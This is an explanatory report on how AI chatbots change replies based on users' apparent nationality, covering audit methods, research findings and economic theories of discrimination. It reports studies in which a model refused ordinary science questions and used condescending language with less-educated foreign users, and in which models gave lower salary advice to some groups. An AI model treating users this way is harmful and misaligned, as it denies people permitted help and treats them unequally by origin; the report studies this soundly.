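# Legal and economic limits on nationality-conditioned behavior in AI systems

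## What nationality-conditioned behavior is

Nationality-conditioned behavior is any difference in an AI system's output caused by a person's nationality or national origin, whether the person stated it or the system inferred it. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the agents that companies build on them to answer customers or sort applications. The models learn from text written all over the world and pick up associations between countries and wages, dishes, laws and family customs, which can affect their replies. A traveler from Toronto probably wants the temperature in Celsius, and nobody would object to a reply that assumes so. But an AI system can also suggest a lower salary, refuse a question or mark down a rental application because of where someone seems to come from, and when an employer or a landlord does that, it may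 be discrimination. Economists have a theory of why people judge individuals by their group, and the United States and the European Union each have laws about when they may not, but the boundaries differ among the theory and the two sets of laws.

To test whether origin causes a difference, researchers hold a request fixed, change only the sign of origin, and compare the replies. A single pair of replies is weak evidence, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT by its maker OpenAI, therefore compared distributions of replies under different user names. In its hypothetical example, a prompt draws education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, for women's and men's names alike. If one reply is picked at random for each name, a quarter of the pairs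 will suggest education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse, even though the name has no effect. The behavior is a property of many replies, so a user looking at one answer usually cannot detect it.

A prompt can also mention a country that isn't the user's. A question about French inheritance tax, for example, should be answered with French law wherever the user is from. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which compares models' answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, distinguishes four kinds of prompt. A prompt may only be written in a given language, state that the user is from a country, ask the model to answer as a person from that country, or ask it to predict what such a person would answer. Only the second kind specifies where the user is from, since language alone is at most a hint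 and role-play and prediction concern someone else.

### Citizenship, origin, residence, language and culture

"Where you're from" can refer to several facts that usually coincide but don't have to. Maral, for example, was born in Beirut to an Armenian family, became a French citizen in her twenties, lives in Houston, and writes to her chatbot in English.

Maral's nationality is French. Nationality is legal membership of a state, or citizenship. The Council of Europe's *European Convention on Nationality* (1997) defines it as "the legal bond between a person and a State" and adds that it does not indicate ethnic origin. Maral can acquire a nationality or give one up. If she kept her Lebanese citizenship, she has two nationalities, and a form with room for only one will record her nationality incompletely.

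Maral's national origin is Lebanese. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court defined national origin as the country where a person was born or, more broadly, the country their ancestors came from. The case concerned a Mexican citizen living in San Antonio whom an employer refused to hire as a seamstress because she was not an American citizen. Naturalization does not change where Maral was born, and she could also have another national origin through ancestry, based on where her great-grandparents came from.

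The International Court of Justice drew much the same line in *Application of the CERD* (2021). Qatar had accused the United Arab Emirates of breaching the UN convention against racial discrimination through measures aimed at Qatari citizens, and argued that "national origin" in the convention covers current nationality. The court held that it does not, reasoning that national origin is a bond to a national or ethnic group at birth, while nationality is a legal attribute that is at a state's discretion and can change during a person's lifetime.

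Ethnic origin, the EU's legal term, is harder to define. It means belonging to a group marked by several factors together. Maral's ethnic origin is probably Armenian. *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling on a Danish public-housing law, lists nationality, religion, language, cultural and traditional origin, and background among the factors. Neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own. The Danish law mixes these notions. It counts "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", and a person born in Denmark can count as a descendant because of their parents' countries of birth or citizenships.

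That leaves residence, language and culture. Maral lives in Texas, which determines her rent, taxes and weather whatever passport she holds. She writes in English, which is not the main language of France or Lebanon. No document records her culture, meaning the habits, tastes and convictions she lives by, and only she can report it. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, point to migration, diaspora and mixed families as reasons why a name may reflect a heritage the person did not grow up in. To run their experiment on names from 30 countries, they still had to equate each culture with one country, an approximation they acknowledge.

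### How origin enters a system

A chatbot cannot check Maral's passport. It can only infer her origin from cues in its input, such as a name, a language, a location or a stated country. Her cues conflict. Her surname suggests Armenia, her internet address suggests the United States, and her question about renewing a passport at the consulate suggests France. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested several cues for the same group, including first names, dialect, earlier conversations and plain labels, and found that they did not change the replies in the same way. The study covered race and gender in the United States, but there is little reason to expect nationality cues to be more consistent.

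An AI system gets information about a user's origin in four ways. The simplest is for the user to state it, in the conversation or in a stored profile such as ChatGPT's custom instructions.

The model may also infer a user's nationality. Researchers call this implicit personalization, which *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes as a model deducing a user's background from nuances in the prompt and modifying its response accordingly. Names are the obvious clue. A chatbot may ask for one, a user may paste in a CV, or a memory feature may keep the name from an earlier chat. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats. Someone who gives a name to sign a cover letter has not asked for advice suited to a nationality. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized chatbots affect people over time, treats the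 difference between supplied and inferred information as important. Its system prompts told the model to use what participants had supplied and not to speculate about them further. The study calls adjustments based on the model's own inferences "second-order personalising" and leaves them for later research.

The third route is through companies, which can be developers, deployers or both. A developer builds a model, and a deployer puts it to use with customers, applicants or staff. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on its models, which in this report's terms is usually a deployer.

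A deployer can include a user's national origin in the instructions a model receives with every conversation, or in a profile attached to them. *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems* (2025) presents a working prototype in which a user uploads a structured profile that includes nationality (Luxembourg in the example). The software adds the profile to the conversation with an instruction to adapt responses to it.

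A deployer can also do this without knowing. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reports that after they turned on the web search tool without supplying a location, the model placed the user in the United States. A reply said this was expected and advised developers to set the location in their applications. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its customers may be unaware of messages it inserts above theirs, and that end users may be unaware of both. If Maral spends the summer in Beirut and uses an app built this way, the model may place her in the United States, and she and the app's maker may never find out.

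Last, a law may require nationality-conditioned behavior. Differentiation by nationality is common in the legislation of most countries, as the International Court of Justice observed in the Qatari case. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1973 that, since 1914, federal regulations had denied noncitizens the right to enter competitive examinations for government jobs. An AI agent checking applications under such a rule would have to ask about citizenship. Many other legal requirements depend on the country where a service operates, regardless of the user's nationality. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises to tell ChatGPT users in each response when it has left out information for legal reasons, and what type of information.

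That promise is part of OpenAI's policy on localization, which means adapting one model for everyone in a country or market. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, and eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported plans for a version fitted to the dialect, culture and law of the United Arab Emirates. Localization doesn't have to involve guessing anything about an individual. Maral, on an exchange in Tallinn, for example, would get the Estonian version like everybody else in the class.

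### What can change

The smallest changes are in format: currency, units, dates and spelling. Changes in tone are larger, such as a more formal register or simpler words. The substance of advice can also change, such as which job to apply for or how much money to ask for. The system can also refuse to answer. If it sells or lends, a customer's origin can change the price or the terms.

All of these affect the user. A system can also make or influence decisions about third parties, who are not in the conversation and may not know it took place. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness toward the user "first-person" and fairness toward people whom a system ranks or screens "third-person." They note that one chat can involve both. For example, when Lakisha asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily, the reply affects Emily too.

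OpenAI allows localization to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts presented. However, much advice is neither tone nor fact, such as whether to put a career before one's parents, which a model can't answer correctly from facts alone.

### Five cases

Five cases cover most of this ground.

In the format case, an assistant infers that a user is in India and gives sums in rupees. Duck.ai, the search company DuckDuckGo's chat service, already does something similar. It guesses a user's global region from their IP address and gives the model a preferred system of units. Because the cue is location rather than nationality, an American on vacation in Goa would also get rupees.

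In the salary case, a user with a Nigerian name asks what pay to request and gets a lower figure than others do. In one prompt that Tonneau and colleagues used, the user has an offer as a software engineer at a large company in Seattle, a computer science degree and three years of freelance work, and wants a single number. The prompt already includes every legitimate determinant of pay, so race and gender should make no difference. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) similarly sets its salary questions in Denver in 2024. Nationality is slightly less clear-cut because a work visa can affect someone's bargaining position, but a name does not reveal who needs one. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) found such a gap in two early models, which associated Mexico with the lowest median salaries among the nationalities it tested.

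In the refusal case, a user who says she is from Iran asks a chemistry question, and the model refuses to answer, though it answers the same question for other users. She stated her origin herself, but "from Iran" is ambiguous. She could be an Iranian citizen, a resident of Tehran, or an American citizen in Ohio who left Iran at age three.

In the screening case, an employer's or landlord's AI agent reads applications and gives lower scores to people whose names, schools or languages suggest a particular origin. The applicants are third parties who typed nothing into the system and see at most a rejection.

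In the values case, a user writes in Arabic about a job offer abroad and aging parents at home, and gets advice that leans further toward family duty than an English speaker would get. Arabic is a weak cue to nationality because it is an official language in some twenty countries, and the model may not be using it as a cue at all. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to surveys of moral and social values with those of American and Chinese participants. The models resembled the Americans more, but the gap narrowed when the questions were in Chinese, and also when the prompt told the model that it was from China. If the language of a prompt shifts the values in the reply without the model guessing who is writing, this case is a borderline example of nationality-conditioned behavior, though the user gets the same advice whether or not the model makes that guess.

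An economist, an American court and a European court would each ask a different question about these cases. The economist would ask whether the system uses origin to estimate something it cannot observe about a person, such as the pay she would accept, and whether the estimate is accurate. If the system estimates nothing, the usual explanation for the worse treatment is prejudice. The American court would ask whether someone was treated worse because of national origin in a setting that a discrimination statute covers, such as employment or housing. The European court would ask whether someone was treated less favorably on a ground that EU law protects, such as ethnic origin, or whether a rule that looks neutral puts a group defined by such a ground at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Their answers can differ, in part because the accuracy of the estimate is central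 to the economist's question but is not part of the American court's.

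## How models respond to signs of a user's origin

Most of the evidence on nationality-conditioned behavior comes from counterfactual audits, which change only the cue to the user's origin. Social scientists have long used a similar method on employers and officials, sending them matched letters under different names and counting the replies. Chatbots are easier to test because an auditor can ask them the same question thousands of times, in a fresh conversation each time.

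### How a counterfactual audit works

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot suggests lower pay to Nigerians. She starts with a salary question that includes everything that should affect the answer, such as the job, the city and the applicant's experience. She writes one version with an added cue such as "I am from Nigeria," another with "I am from Canada" instead, and a baseline with no cue. She runs each version many times, or repeats the comparison with many questions, because the replies vary.

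Next she scores the replies. A salary is already a number, and a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, but a paragraph of advice needs a reader. Auditors often give that job to another language model and check a sample of its verdicts against human ones. Finally, she compares the averages. If Y(q, c) is the mean score of the replies to question q with cue c, the audit estimates the average, over all the questions, of

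Y(q, Nigeria) − Y(q, Canada)

and a statistical test shows whether the gap is larger than chance would be likely to produce. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in twenty passes the test even if the cue does nothing, so an audit with hundreds of comparisons needs a stricter one.

If a researcher compared a chatbot's responses to "I am from Nigeria" with its responses to a baseline that mentions no country, she couldn't tell whether a difference came from mentioning Nigeria in particular or from mentioning any country. A chatbot that suggested lower salaries whenever anyone mentioned a country would then look biased against Nigerians.

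### Refusals and wrong answers

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an early audit of models by users' country of origin. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They put a short user biography before each question and used the question without a biography as the control. They counted each reply as correct, incorrect or refused.

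The biographies make each user's origin and education obvious. Alexei comes from a small village in Russia, had little schooling, fishes, fixes old cars and writes in broken English. Jimmy comes from a small town in Texas and has similar hobbies and equally little schooling. Dr. Anika Patel, from Mumbai, has a PhD in astrophysics and apologizes for her English.

Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers 10.9% of the time, against 3.61% for the control. It refused less educated Americans 3.01% of the time and highly educated foreigners 3.77%, so only the combination of less education and foreign origin made a difference. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama 3 refused less educated non-native speakers about as often as it refused the control. One SciQ question asks which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude answered "nuclear"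 when there was no user biography, but told a less educated Russian user that it was not comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read through the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones.

To look at country alone, they adapted the online biographies of real PhD students and compared users from the United States, Iran and China. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences by country. Claude did, and the differences grew when the biographies described people with little education. Its scores on the science questions, which were 95.6% without a biography, were as follows:

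| Country in the biography | Highly educated (man / woman) | Less educated (man / woman) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 95.2% / 95.0% | 92.3% / 91.6% |
| Iran | 92.9% / 91.3% | 79.8% / 80.1% |
| China | 95.7% / 95.3% | 84.8% / 82.8% |

On TruthfulQA, Claude did worse for highly educated Iranian users (75.8% for the man and 72.3% for the woman) than for the control (78.2%), but better for highly educated Chinese users (82.2% and 81.0%). Being foreign evidently did not lower scores by itself.

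The penalty for Iranians with little schooling appeared in both experiments, but the one for Iranian PhD students depended on which biographies the researchers used. In the experiment with more closely matched biographies, Claude scored 94.8% on SciQ for a highly educated Iranian and 94.1% for a highly educated American. For the less educated pair, it scored 69.3% for the Iranian and 91.7% for the American. The PhD students' biographies also differed in wording, residence and university as well as origin, since the Iranian student is at the University of Tehran and the American one is at the University of Washington.

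The refusal case, in which a user from Iran gets no answer to a chemistry question, thus has a precedent, but in one model from 2024 and mainly for users who also seemed uneducated. Newer results are mixed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) followed up on this work by asking two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, for one-sentence completions of Wikipedia passages on race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity (Black, Singaporean or White), and in others the request was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Stating an identity increased refusals for Black users. Using dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero, but the replies were more negative in tone on sensitive topics.

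Larger recent models seem less prone to refuse, at least on everyday matters. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, collected 840 replies to personal dilemmas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None was a refusal, although most of the prompts named a country outside the West. But replies to questions about one's parents may not show how models handle questions about nuclear fission. Neither study put science questions to a large current model on behalf of an Iranian with little schooling, which would show whether the old problem is gone.

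Quiz scores may also miss differences in how models treat users. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* made 720 comparisons of quiz scores between personas, including expatriates, migrants and refugees, on four models. Only five differences were significant, and two remained so after correction for the number of tests. However, the prompts assigned the personas to the model rather than to the user, so the result concerns role-play and provides little evidence about how a model treats a migrant who asks it a question.

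### Names

A user's name is a weaker sign of origin than a biography, and a much more common one. Pawar and colleagues took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries and asked four open models for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. A judge model decided whether each reply favored a particular culture, and agreed with human annotators on 95% of a sample of 300. The models favored some cultures even without a name, mostly Japanese and Indian ones, so the researchers subtracted that default:

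effect of the name = share of culture-specific replies with the name − share without it

Llama's replies favored the matching culture roughly 40 to 50 percentage points more often with Korean and Russian names than with no name. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had no such effect, and in some models they made replies about the matching culture slightly rarer. A small minority of names produced most of the culture-specific replies. Models were much more likely to adapt their replies to a name when the question contained the word "tradition". GPT-4o-mini behaved similarly, though the researchers tested it on half as many names.

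Many names are common in several countries, but the models tended to associate them with only one or two. With the name James, 12.2% of replies leaned toward American culture and 0.6% toward Canadian. With Juan, 13.9% of replies made Mexican suggestions and 3% made Peruvian ones. A Canadian named James will hardly notice, but a Juan from Lima who asks what to cook for a family holiday may wonder why the suggestions are Mexican.

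OpenAI's own study found much smaller effects. Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations, replayed them with different names in the chatbot's memory, and had GPT-4o compare the replies. The study covered six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, and 66 common tasks. On 100,000 random chats with GPT-4o-mini, it found no significant difference in quality between groups of names. To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted the pairs of replies that fit a harmful stereotype and subtracted the pairs that fit its reverse. For gender, this net rate was below 1% in every domain, and story writing had the highest rate of any task.

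Responses to individual prompts could still vary widely with the user's name. When a user asked for "5 simple projects for ece," which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, the model suggested engineering projects 95% of the time if the user's name was Anthony and about half the time if it was Ashley.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. One asked about food and clothes, where it is tempting to guess a user's culture, and counted any cultural tailoring. OpenAI's study used whatever people had typed into ChatGPT, often about code or cover letters, and counted only harmful stereotypes. Its names also represented genders and four US racial groups, not nationalities, and the judge agreed with human raters less on race than on gender (the correlation was 0.86 for gender and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names).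 OpenAI's reassuring results therefore don't show how models treat the Nigerian name in the salary case.

Name-swap tests also don't measure how models respond to the other ways users reveal who they are. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people from different groups write differently and about different things, and a name swap leaves the message unchanged.

### Writing style and earlier conversation

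In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether a person's writing affects how a model answers their later questions. They used a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, which also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity, and regions of birth and residence. They placed each conversation before the same new questions, such as "Should I see a doctor about this?", so that the model saw a real person's writing first. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the correct answers did not depend on who was asking. The models were Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

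Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. The differences were small, at most a little over $400. Both models were also more likely to advise users from most non-White groups to seek medical care than White users with the same symptoms, but less likely to advise users of mixed ethnicity to do so. More caution is not clearly worse treatment, since missing a necessary visit can cost more than making an unnecessary one.

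Kearney and colleagues measured sensitivity and bias separately. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a group gets significantly different answers, and bias is a consistent lean in one direction across all questions. A model can be very sensitive but hardly biased if it favors a group on some questions and disfavors it on others. For region of birth and region of residence, sensitivity reached 50% or more of the questions in some areas. That figure is somewhat inflated because, for medicine and law, the researchers had picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where answers change most easily.

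This is the most realistic of the audits and the hardest to interpret, partly because it is unclear what caused the differences in advice. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa and nearly all the Africans were Black, so the analysis of birth region could not separate origin from race. Some participants may have simply told the chatbot where they were from. Participants also talked about different subjects, and someone whose last conversation was about rent may get different salary advice from someone who asked about religion, regardless of where either was born.

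### Salary advice by migrant status

In the salary experiment from *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, users told Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen 2.5 Plus that they were, for example, female, Hispanic or refugees, and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in one of five fields. The researchers repeated each question 30 times.

The personas differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%). Expatriates tended to get higher figures and refugees mostly lower ones. The researchers then combined the personas with the highest and lowest averages into a "Male Asian expatriate" and a "Female Hispanic refugee", and the man got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 tests. This comparison shows how far the effects can add up, but it deliberately pairs extremes and can't separate the effects of sex, ethnicity and migration.

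None of these personas includes a country. "Expatriate" suggests a professional on a company posting, and "refugee" suggests someone who had to leave a career behind. The prompt specified experience only as "junior" or "senior", so these words may affect the model's answer by implying different amounts of experience. That could explain some of the gap without any reaction to foreignness, but a refugee with ten years of experience could still get the lower number.

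### Prompt language and stated country

The language of a prompt can also shift advice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to advise people on universities, cities to move to and travel destinations. They translated the prompts into six languages, and each prompt asked the model to score three options out of 10. In the example that gave the paper its title, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing a 7 when prompted in English and a 10 when prompted in Chinese.

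The models generally gave a country higher scores when the prompt was in that country's language. GPT-4 was nearly consistent across languages for English-speaking countries but not for others. When it explained its reasoning, its score for the United States was 0.01 higher in English than its average across all languages, while its score for China was 0.52 higher in Chinese. Asking for reasons did not reliably reduce this gap, and for GPT-3.5 it increased the gap for China from 0.19 to 0.68.

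Liu and colleagues never told the models where the user was from, so their result is a borderline example, like the values case. A prompt in Chinese might lead a model to guess that the user is Chinese, or it might only lead the model to draw on what Chinese writers say about Tsinghua.

To separate the effect of language from that of a stated country, Jeripity Venkata gave the models the same ten dilemmas in English and in the main language of the user's country, each with and without a sentence such as "I am from India." The dilemmas covered topics such as arranged marriage, a career that one's parents oppose, and whether to question a doctor. Two judge models rated each reply from 1 (collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (individualist).

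Stating a country moved all three models' advice toward the collectivist end, by about 1.2 standard deviations for Gemini, 0.6 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude. Prompts in the local language that didn't state a country moved the advice the same way, but less. When the country was already stated, switching from English to the local language moved Claude's advice a further 0.14 points toward collectivism and Gemini's 0.14 points back toward individualism. GPT-5.4's change was small enough to be due to chance.

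This is the closest evidence for the values case, and it suggests that a user who mentions a country gets different advice about the same problem. It is less clear how much of the shift depends on which country the user mentions. The baseline was the English version without a country, and no prompt included the sentence "I am from the United States." If that sentence also changed the advice, part of the effect would come from mentioning any country. Comparing the countries named in the prompts with one another would avoid this problem.

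Jeripity Venkata compared the advice with World Values Survey answers from the users' compatriots and found that the advice was still more individualist, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training text. These gaps depend on putting advice and survey answers on the same scale, and the two match only loosely, with a country's attitude to divorce standing in for its attitude to arranged marriage. The shifts between prompts are more reliable because they don't depend on the survey, although the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58).

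### Cues that disagree

Names, dialects and plain statements can all indicate a user's origin, but an audit that tests only one of these cues may not show how a model responds to the others. In a study of race and gender in the United States, Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and found that different cues for the same group did not produce roughly the same results.

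For each prompt, the study measured how far a cue moved the reply from the reply without any cue, and then correlated these shifts. Different lists of Black names gave almost identical patterns (0.99). Names and explicit labels such as "User is a Black male" correlated at 0.84, but African American English correlated with the other cues at only 0.49. The way a user revealed their race affected the shifts more than which race it was. Black and White users with the same kind of cue got very similar shifts (0.98), while users of the same race with different cues got less similar ones (0.66).

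An auditor could therefore reach the opposite conclusion by choosing a different cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favored Black users and another favored White users, both by statistically significant margins. Gender cues conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine combinations. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with the direction most cues supported 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

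Some of this inconsistency arises because the models often fail to recognize the cue. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 99.3% of prompts with an explicit label, 9% to 36% of those with a typically Black name (depending on the list of names), and under 2% of those with an earlier conversation. The models' guesses predicted their advice better than the race the researchers meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,200 more in salary when it inferred that a user was Black, while the intended race had no significant effect.

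Signs of a user's origin also change other features of a prompt. An earlier conversation makes a prompt longer and harder to read, while the dialect prompts were easier to read than the originals. Reading difficulty predicted the advice in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black but had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It was therefore probably responding to the form of the words. This fits Haq and Saldías's results, in which an explicit profile and a dialect moved refusals in opposite directions.

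This is a serious objection to nearly every audit described here, but it has limits. With millions of prompts, very small gaps count as reversals, and even OLMo 2's dialect gaps were only 4% to 8%. The direction that most cues support is also not necessarily the true one. Race and gender in the United States may be a special case, because developers have worked hard to remove those biases and what remains may be mostly noise. For national origin, the stated countries and local languages in Jeripity Venkata's audit moved advice in the same direction on average, though by different amounts. But that is one study with one kind of outcome, and it doesn't show that Nigerian names and Nigerian English would move suggested salaries in the same direction.

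### What an audit can prove about origin

A well-run audit shows that a cue changed the output. It is stronger evidence than a comparison of chat logs from two countries because the auditor decides which prompts contain the cue, so differences between real users cannot explain the result. The finding holds for the tested model, questions and settings, but it may not hold for the product people use, because companies add instructions and filters that are absent when researchers query a model directly.

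In the audit formula, however, c is the cue, not the user's origin. To conclude that origin caused the difference, the auditor also has to show that the model took the cue as a sign of origin and that the cue changed nothing else important. A name that the model doesn't connect with Nigeria fails the first condition. Alexei's biography fails the second, because it changes his country, his schooling and his English together.

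A plain statement of country comes closest to meeting both conditions, provided the comparison uses the same sentence with a different country. Adding a city of residence to every version would also remove the ambiguity of "from Iran." However, few people begin a chemistry question by saying where they are from. Real conversations show what users would experience, but they mix origin with topic, style and education. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues, reporting the result for each instead of one average, and measuring what else each cue changes. Asking the model to guess the user's origin also helps, although its answer may not reflect whatever produced the advice.

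An audit that finds nothing, like OpenAI's, likewise rules out only an effect of the cue it tested.

Whether the model reacted to the user's country or to the user's grammar affects the remedy and can matter in court, where the rules on causation differ from those in statistics, though it makes little difference to the user who was refused. Alexei's case would be easy to check by giving the man from Texas the same broken English and the man from Russia fluent English, then seeing which of them Claude refuses.

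## Statistical discrimination and how it differs from prejudice

An audit can show that an AI system gives Nigerian applicants lower scores, but not why. Economists define discrimination as treating otherwise identical people differently because of their group. It can come from dislike of the group, from an accurate belief about it, or from a mistaken belief about it. The remedy depends on the cause. Correct figures on Nigerian applicants might change the decisions of an employer who underestimated them, but probably not those of one who dislikes them.

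### Three definitions

Taste-based discrimination is treating a group worse out of dislike, at a cost to oneself. The idea comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), written when economists usually assumed that employers cared only about workers' productivity. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker recalls adding "discrimination coefficients" to allow for prejudice. An employer with a coefficient of 0.1 against Nigerians acts as if their wages were 10% higher than they are. He turns down a Nigerian accountant who would work for $50,000 and hires an equally good Canadian for $54,000, so his prejudice costs him $4,000 a year.

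Prejudice costs firms money, so competition from less prejudiced firms should limit it. But Becker thought customers and coworkers were far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and he saw no general reason to expect competition to remove discrimination by those groups. For example, a dealership whose customers avoid Nigerian salesmen may lose money by hiring one.

Statistical discrimination is the use of group membership to estimate something about an individual that cannot be observed directly, and it requires no dislike of the group. The founding papers, by Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), explain inequality differently, as Fang and Moro (2010) point out in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*. Phelps started from an existing difference between groups, either in average productivity or in how reliably employers' tests measure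 their members. In Arrow's model the groups start out identical, but employers expect less of one group, which gives its members less reason to acquire skills and so makes the expectation come true.

Arrow's theory has three conditions. Employers can see a worker's group for free, they have to pay to learn the worker's true productivity, and they have some preconception about each group. A chatbot meets the first condition whenever a prompt contains a name, and its training text supplies the preconceptions. The second condition often fails, because a chatbot can ask users what they prefer.

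Statistical discrimination is inaccurate when it rests on false beliefs about the group. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways such beliefs arise. People exaggerate real differences, as when they assume that most Floridians are old because Florida has more old people than other states. They may also lack information. An employer may know a group's average ability but not realize that the members who apply to her are unusually able.

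Economists have mostly neglected the possibility that discrimination comes from inaccurate beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62% discussed whether discrimination was taste-based or statistical, but only seven papers tested for inaccurate beliefs. One reason is an early argument in Aigner and Cain's *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). They found a theory based on employers' mistakes even harder to accept than one based on tastes, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for his money, while a mistaken one loses to competitors who know better. Bohren and colleagues reply that employers often get too little feedback to correct themselves. An employer who never hires Nigerians, for example, won't find out how well they would have done.

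### The signal model

Suppose an assistant has to estimate how much a user cares about living near family, on a scale from 0 to 100. Call the true value q. In the user's country, q has a mean of α and a variance of V, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The user then makes a remark that gives some indication of q. Treat the remark as a signal

y = q + u,

where u is noise that averages zero, is unrelated to q and has variance N. Aigner and Cain wrote about a worker's skill and a test score, but the algebra is the same.

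The assistant needs a rule of the form a + b·y that makes the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) as small as possible. The best slope b is the covariance of q and y divided by the variance of y. Because the noise is unrelated to q, that equals

γ = V / (V + N).

For the estimate to be right on average, a must equal (1 − γ)α. The best estimate is therefore

(1 − γ)α + γy,

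which is a weighted average of the country's mean and the user's own signal. If the remark is perfectly clear, N is zero, γ is 1 and the country drops out. If the remark is hopelessly vague, γ is close to 0 and everyone from the country gets the same estimate. The mean squared error that remains is (1 − γ)V.

Suppose two equally large countries have mean q of 45 and 55, with a standard deviation of 20 within each, so that V = 400. The two distributions of q overlap a lot. If q follows a bell curve in each country, a random person from the first has a higher value than a random person from the second about 36% of the time.

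An assistant that ignores country and knows nothing else about the user should guess 50. Each country's mean is 5 points from that guess, so the error is 400 + 5² = 425. If the assistant uses the country, the error is 400. Suppose the user then makes a remark with a noise variance of 400. An assistant that uses the country has a γ of 0.5, and its error falls to 200. If it ignores the country, it starts from the combined population's variance of 425, so its error falls to 425 × 400 / 825, or about 206.

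| What the user has revealed | Error ignoring country | Error knowing country |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 425 | 400 |
| One remark | 206 | 200 |
| Four such remarks | 81 | 80 |

A single remark cuts the error by more than half, and after that, knowing the country adds little. Real countries may differ more or less than these two, depending on the trait.

An assistant usually has to guess the country, too. Suppose it guesses wrong at a rate of e for both countries and treats every guess as certain. A wrong guess puts the estimate 10 points from the right mean, which adds 10² to the error, so before the user has said anything the average error is

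400 + 100e.

At e = 0.25 this equals 425, and at higher values of e the assistant would do better to ignore country. After one remark the error is 200 + 25e, so a wrong guess does less damage, but using country also gains less, and the break-even rate is still about one in four.

The damage comes from treating the guess as certain. An assistant that allowed for its own error rate, e, would start from 50 and move only 5(1 − 2e) points toward the country it guessed. Its error before any remark would be 425 − 25(1 − 2e)², which is never worse than ignoring country. With one guess in four wrong, it would estimate 47.5 or 52.5, for an error of about 419. The models that Pawar and colleagues tested tended to connect a name common in several countries with only one or two of them, so they don't seem to allow for their errors.

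Even a perfectly accurate estimate leads the assistant to treat identical people differently. If two users, one from each country, both have a true value of 60 and make one remark each, the assistant will on average estimate 52.5 for the user from the first country and 57.5 for the other. Aigner and Cain called the equivalent inequality between equally able workers "profoundly disturbing," but they did not count it as economic discrimination between groups, because each group's average pay still matches its average productivity. They added that a legal definition of discrimination need not follow the economic one.

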